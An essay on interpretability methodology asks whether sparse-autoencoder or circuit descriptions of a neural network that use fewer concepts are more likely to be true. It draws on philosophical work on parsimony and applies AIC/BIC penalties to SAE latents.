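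The coloured shapes show the same pattern if we allow definitions with "and", "or" and "not". The four yes-or-no concepts "green", "blue", "square" and "triangle" are enough to identify every picture, since a shape that is neither green nor blue must be red, and one that is neither square nor triangular must be a circle. Four is the minimum, because three concepts have only eight combinations of answers and there are nine pictures.

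But there are 172,972,800 different sets of four yes-or-no concepts that distinguish all nine pictures. Only nine of these sets consist of two ordinary colours and two forms. Most of the others contain at least one concept that would seem as strange to us as grue, such as "red circle, green square or blue triangle". So even if we know that the minimum is four, we know almost nothing about which concepts a network uses.

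The closest experiment with a real network is probably Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE, which had about one meta-latent for every 20 latents it had to reconstruct. But the researchers chose that number in advance and the reconstruction was incomplete, so it isn't an estimate of the smallest sufficient vocabulary. A closer counterpart would look for the smallest set of latents from the original dictionary that can reconstruct the rest within stated limits on error and sparsity. Researchers could then check whether different searches find the same latents or only sets of the same size.

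## Does a description with fewer concepts deserve more belief?

When one description of a network uses fewer concepts than another, it deserves more belief if it rules out more possible observations and still fits the actual ones. If both descriptions predict the same activations and the same effects of every edit to the network, the one with fewer concepts may be easier to use, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

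The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* similarly distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler theories. Under the epistemic version, we should believe the simpler of two otherwise equal theories. The methodological version is much easier to justify because it only requires us to adopt the simpler one as a working theory.

### A short description and a simple network

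Whether researchers should prefer short descriptions is a separate question from whether the network itself is parsimonious. If a network gives each of the nine coloured shapes an unrelated direction, describing it with the six simple concepts would get the activations wrong, because the step from red to blue differs from one form to another. Preferring a short description doesn't make this network simpler, and the additive network stays just as simple when we describe it with nine SAE latents.

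Some research concerns the simplicity of the network itself. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* makes the claim in its title, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already favours functions that a short program can compute. Neither result would show that a particular six-latent description is correct. A short program can also use many concepts, for example by generating them from a rule.

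A short description also doesn't show that the network is simple, since it may fit well because it leaves out whatever was hard to describe. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 missed enough to make the model perform as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute. Inferring either a short description from a simple network or a simple network from a short description requires a further premise about how such networks store information. Shai and colleagues' experiments support such a premise for small transformers, but only for data with known independent parts.

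A correct description of a parsimonious network wouldn't show that the phenomenon the network models is simple. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes a faithful report of what a model computes from a true account of the phenomenon it models. A network might predict grammar well with few concepts even if grammar itself works quite differently.

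### One neutrino or ten

Beta decay, in which a radioactive atom emits an electron, puzzled physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. Total energy and total spin (a property of particles) should stay the same, but some energy and a spin of 1/2 were missing afterwards. Pauli suggested that the atom also emits an unseen particle, the neutrino, and Fermi worked out the theory.

Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, points out that two particles with a spin of 1/4 each would have explained the missing spin equally well, as would seventeen million particles with suitably tiny spins. Each of these theories posits one new kind of particle, so they differ only in the number of particles. As far as Nolan could discover, Fermi never discussed more than one, and Pauli mentioned the possibility only in passing. If a smaller number were no advantage, they should have suspended judgement about the number,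 and Nolan finds it hard to believe that they were wrong not to.

This is evidence that good physicists prefer fewer particles, but it doesn't explain why they are right to. *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power* (Baker, 2003) offers an explanation. If each decay emitted ten neutrinos, each with a spin of 1/20, we would need to explain why no experiment had ever found a missing spin of 1/20 or 9/20. If each decay emits only one neutrino, the explanation is that no particles with such small spins exist. The ten-neutrino theory needs an extra law that neutrinos always come in tens, which makes the theory more complicated and itself needs explaining. The one-neutrino theory is better because it can explain more.

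Baker acknowledges limits to this argument. The missing energy varied continuously, so every version of the theory accounts for it equally well, and without the missing spin there might have been no reason to prefer one neutrino. The preference also weakens if physicists already accept particles with spins of 1/2 and 1/20 on other grounds, because both theories then have to explain why nobody sees a missing spin of 1/20. The argument also covers only cases in which identical things each contribute a share of a total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an attempt by Jansson and Tallant (2017) to extend it to cases such as unseen planets. Several planets could disturb an orbit just as one would, but only if they moved in a few special ways, which is unlikely.

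Suppose one SAE has a latent with direction w, and another SAE rebuilds the same activations with two latents that always fire together, each pointing along w at half the strength. These two latents are like two half-sized neutrinos. But the strength of a feature usually varies, as the missing energy did, so we can't ask why nobody ever sees half of it. Baker's argument then gives us no reason to believe in one latent instead of two.

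The argument does apply if the two latents have different directions, a and b, that add up to w. The two-latent account allows a to occur without b. If that never happens, a single feature explains why, while the two-latent account needs an extra rule to exclude it.

Baker's reasoning does not support the kind of economy that an SAE's sparsity penalty rewards. If a dictionary already needs "blue" and "square" for other pictures, describing a blue square with both posits nothing new, even though it uses two latents instead of a single "blue square" latent.

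### When two latents are evidence of one feature

In the encyclopedia article *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) writes that scientists often use parsimony to infer a single cause when two things keep happening together. He holds that the inference is only as good as the empirical assumptions behind it, and that evidence for a common cause doesn't tell us what the cause is. If two latents have fired together on thousands of texts, the cause may be one feature of the network or a correlation in the texts. For example, a tennis latent and a French latent would fire together if every tennis article in the sample were in French and every French article were about tennis.

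Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, explains inferences to simpler theories by likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the data. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb plus a computer crash, because two separate faults would probably have happened at different times. If you instead come home after six months and find both off, the two faults are the better explanation, even though one cause is still simpler, because each fault had six months in which to happen and power failures are usually short. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer either explanation beyond the difference in likelihood.

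We can do the same calculation for latents. Suppose that at least one of two latents fired on each of 20 texts, and that both fired every time. If a single feature drives both, the probability of this record is 1. If there are two features, let c be the chance that both are present when either is. If every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of the record is

$$\int_0^1 c^{20}\,dc = \frac{1}{21}$$

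The record therefore favours one feature by 21 to 1, and after 1,000 texts the ratio would be 1,001 to 1. But if we know that these texts always combine the two topics, c is 1 from the start. Both accounts then give the record a probability of 1, so collecting more of these texts would not help us choose between them.

A ratio of 21 to 1 may also not be enough to make one feature probable. If the odds were 100 to 1 against it beforehand, they are still about 5 to 1 against it. Sober warns against confusing evidence that makes a hypothesis more plausible with evidence that makes it plausible outright. He also distinguishes a "razor of silence", by which we leave the second feature out of the account, from a "razor of denial", by which we conclude that it doesn't exist. Texts that always combine the two topics would justify silence at most, because to justify denial we would have to find no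 second feature in texts or edits where one would be detectable.

Huemer reviews three other accounts of why simpler theories might be more probable, and they help less with latents:

- Science has succeeded with methods that include a preference for simplicity. Interpretability has no comparable record, because outside toy networks researchers have hardly ever learned the true inventory. Huemer also worries that this defence is circular, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concedes that non-circular defences of the razor remain hard to find.
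- A theory can't posit fewer than zero things, but there is no upper limit, so the probabilities must eventually shrink as the number grows. They could still be higher for two features than for one, or highest for ten million.
- Complex theories are more numerous, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. Infinitely many pairs of directions add up to w. This is a good reason to doubt any particular pair, but it isn't a reason to doubt that there is some pair.

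### Why the argument stalls in philosophy

Huemer then asks whether any of these accounts supports the usual appeals to parsimony in philosophy. Physicalists, who hold that mental states are nothing over and above physical ones, often claim an advantage over dualists because they posit fewer kinds of thing. But dualists can adjust the laws that connect mind and brain to fit whatever correlations scientists find, and physicalists can adjust which physical states they match with which mental states. Neither view runs a greater risk of conflicting with the evidence, so physicalism gains no extra support from the evidence by being simpler. Huemer reaches the same conclusion about whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things. He allows that the result might differ for another account of parsimony or another philosophical dispute.

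The coloured shapes raise a scientific question and one closer to philosophy. Nine latents with freely chosen directions can fit any nine activation vectors, but six simple latents fit only if the difference between the red and blue vectors is the same for every shape. If a network's activations meet this condition, that is good evidence that it stores colour and shape additively.

However, someone could list the nine compounds and add a rule that each compound's direction is the sum of a colour direction and a form direction. This description predicts exactly the same activations with three more items. The evidence supports the additive rule, which both descriptions contain, and doesn't favour the shorter list.

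### What AIC and BIC charge for a latent

Statisticians have several formulas for balancing fit against complexity. In 1973 Akaike proposed one that estimates how well a model will predict new data. *Mixture Components Inference for Sparse Regression* (2022) gives it alongside the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2r, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + r\ln N$$

Here L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, r is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of data points. The model with the lowest value is preferred. BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does when there are more than seven data points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober don't think the two criteria conflict, because AIC can be used to seek accurate predictions and BIC to seek the model that is probably true. But *Model selection for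 stochastic dynamics* (2025) notes that BIC is sure to find the true model, given enough data, only if that model is among the candidates. If activations aren't exact sums of a finite list of directions, no dictionary is the true model, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a new latent adds 4,096 numbers to the decoder. Suppose we have a million tokens, treat them as independent and ignore the encoder. Under AIC, the latent must raise ln L by more than 4,096 nats, or 0.0041 nats per token. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit.) Under BIC, it must raise ln L by more than 4,096 × ln(1,000,000)/2, which is about 28,300 nats, or 0.028 nats per token.

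If the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every dimension, we can restate these thresholds as the share of the squared error that the latent must remove. That share is 2/N for AIC and (ln N)/N for BIC, regardless of the layer's width.

| Tokens | AIC, nats per token | BIC, nats per token | AIC, share of error | BIC, share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0041 | 0.028 | 2 in a million | 14 in a million |
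| 1 billion | 0.0000041 | 0.000042 | 2 in a billion | 21 in a billion |

Both thresholds fall towards zero as the data grow, so neither criterion limits the number of latents unless extra latents stop reducing the error. By Gao and colleagues' formula, adding one latent to their dictionary of 16 million would remove about 3.3 billionths of the error. With the 40 billion tokens they used, the threshold is only 0.05 billionths for AIC and about 0.6 billionths for BIC, so both would favour a larger dictionary. If the formula held that far, BIC would favour about 67 million latents and AIC about 550 million. With ten times as much text, BIC would favour about 430 million, even though GPT-4 itself would be unchanged.

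The criteria have also failed to limit a count in practice. *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022) fitted clusters with sparse centres to a dataset, and both AIC and BIC kept improving as the number of clusters rose, so choosing the number required stricter criteria.

Even the thresholds depend on how we count data points. *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (2021) uses BIC to choose how sparse a code should be, and takes the number of data points, N, to be the number of samples times their dimension. A million tokens then count as 4.1 billion data points, and the BIC threshold rises from 0.028 to 0.045 nats per token. If we count tokens instead, a dictionary of only 245 latents has more decoder parameters than data points. *Mixture Components Inference for Sparse Regression* recommends a corrected form of AIC when there are many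 parameters relative to the data, but that correction fails once parameters outnumber data points.

Whether AIC and BIC favor merging two latents that always fire together depends on how strongly each one fires. If their strengths stay in proportion, a single latent fits just as well, and both criteria favor merging. If their strengths vary separately, merging them increases the error. Suppose that keeping them separate would remove one millionth of the error. AIC would then favor separate latents if we had more than 2 million tokens, and BIC if we had more than about 17 million.

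### Simplicity as a means to reliable predictions

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a different defence, which treats simplicity as a means to an end. Researchers who want a guarantee that a model will do about as well on new data as on the data they fitted must accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler model. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the argument by Sterkenburg, who stresses that it doesn't assume the truth is simple. The 2025 paper itself doubts that a notion as vague as simplicity has much bearing on decisions.

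For an SAE, this kind of guarantee would concern reconstruction error on new text. It would be a reason to trust the error figure, but it wouldn't show that the latents are the network's features. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* also acknowledges that such justifications depend on the set of models a researcher starts with.

Some statisticians doubt that restricting a model's complexity is useful. *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics* (2010) quotes Neal's view that limiting complexity is "not fruitful when the problem is evidently complex". If a simple model outperforms a complex one, he would look for a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one work. Language is evidently complex, so when a small dictionary does better than a large one on new text, it is at least as likely that the large one was poorly trained as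 that the network has few concepts.

### Explanatory virtues in interpretability

Interpretability researchers need some way to choose between explanations. Two groups studied how networks learn the same algebraic task and reached contradictory explanations that both seem valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from this case and propose a list of explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

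The list comes from four traditions in the philosophy of science. It includes accuracy on known data, precise predictions, success on new data (fruitfulness), consistency, simplicity, falsifiability, the unification of different observations and the use of general laws. An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves

$$\ln(\text{probability of the data given the explanation}) - \text{complexity}$$

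If complexity is the number of adjustable parameters, this quantity is AIC multiplied by −1/2, so it has the same trouble with large datasets.

They distinguish three measures of simplicity: parsimony, which counts the entities an explanation posits; conciseness, which is the explanation's description length; and Kolmogorov complexity. They consider parsimony the weakest, because it is often unclear what qualifies as an entity, and a simple entity counts the same as a complicated one. Their scoring guide gives only partial credit for it. They also treat an SAE's sparsity as a form of parsimony, although counting active latents and counting dictionary items can favour different lists, as they do for the coloured shapes.

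Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate how well four methods account for each virtue. Clustering does poorly at giving a causal mechanism, SAEs do moderately well, and circuits and compact proofs do well. A circuit is a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour. A compact proof turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, and a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee with less computation. SAEs are rated moderate on being hard to vary, partly because some latents can change without much effect on the network's output. None of the methods does well on general laws. The ratings measure how well the methods account for the virtues, so they don't show whether a particular explanation is true.

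They also ask whether cataloguing all the features in a network is much different from naming every species of beetle without learning how the species evolved or interact. If the two are similar, even an exact count of the features wouldn't explain much.

### Where simplicity conflicts with accuracy

A complete record of every calculation in a network is perfectly accurate and causal, but it compresses nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest looking for explanations that can't become simpler without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing simplicity. There are usually many such explanations, and someone still has to choose among them.

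The simplest description can also get the causes wrong. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, can produce the correct answer alone. A circuit containing only A behaves like the whole network and is as small as possible. But if we disable A, the circuit fails while the network still answers correctly because of B, so the circuit misrepresents the effect of disabling A.

Researchers often require circuits to be faithful (they behave like the network), complete (they still behave like it after we remove the same parts from both) and minimal (each part matters, at least after certain others are removed). The circuit with both A and B passes all three tests. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that the three requirements are in tension, and that in some cases no circuit meets them all. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that tests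 of faithfulness disagree partly because the concept leaves important choices open.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) partly accepts the appeal to virtues, treating them as prior probabilities or as limits on which explanations to consider. But it cites work by Méloux and others in which many incompatible circuits were both faithful and minimal. It also constructs a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images, so a preference that treats mirror images alike cannot choose between them. If A and B were exact copies, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B would be such a pair.

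*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses simplicity more modestly. It picks a code in which shorter explanations should also be easier for people to interpret, and it calls the assumption behind this choice a hope instead of a belief. If the assumption is wrong, the code is less efficient, but the formal guarantees still hold. This seems safer than treating simplicity as a sign of truth in general.

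### Evidence or convenience

A description with fewer concepts deserves more belief if the data could have ruled it out without ruling out the longer description. For example, a description that uses one feature instead of two meets this condition if the texts are varied enough that two separate features could have activated on different texts. The shorter description also deserves more belief if we have independent reasons to think that this kind of network reuses its directions, although most of the support then comes from those reasons.

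When no available observation could distinguish between the descriptions, preferring the one with fewer concepts is only a convenience for the reader. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems, treats parsimony as a common proxy for how easily people can understand an explanation. Ease of understanding is a good reason to give an engineer a list of 50 latents instead of 5,000, but it doesn't justify reporting that the network has 50 concepts.

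A new experiment can sometimes provide evidence for choosing between two descriptions when the choice had been a matter of convenience. For example, disabling parts of the next layer helps to show whether that layer uses a single concept of "blue" or separate compounds.
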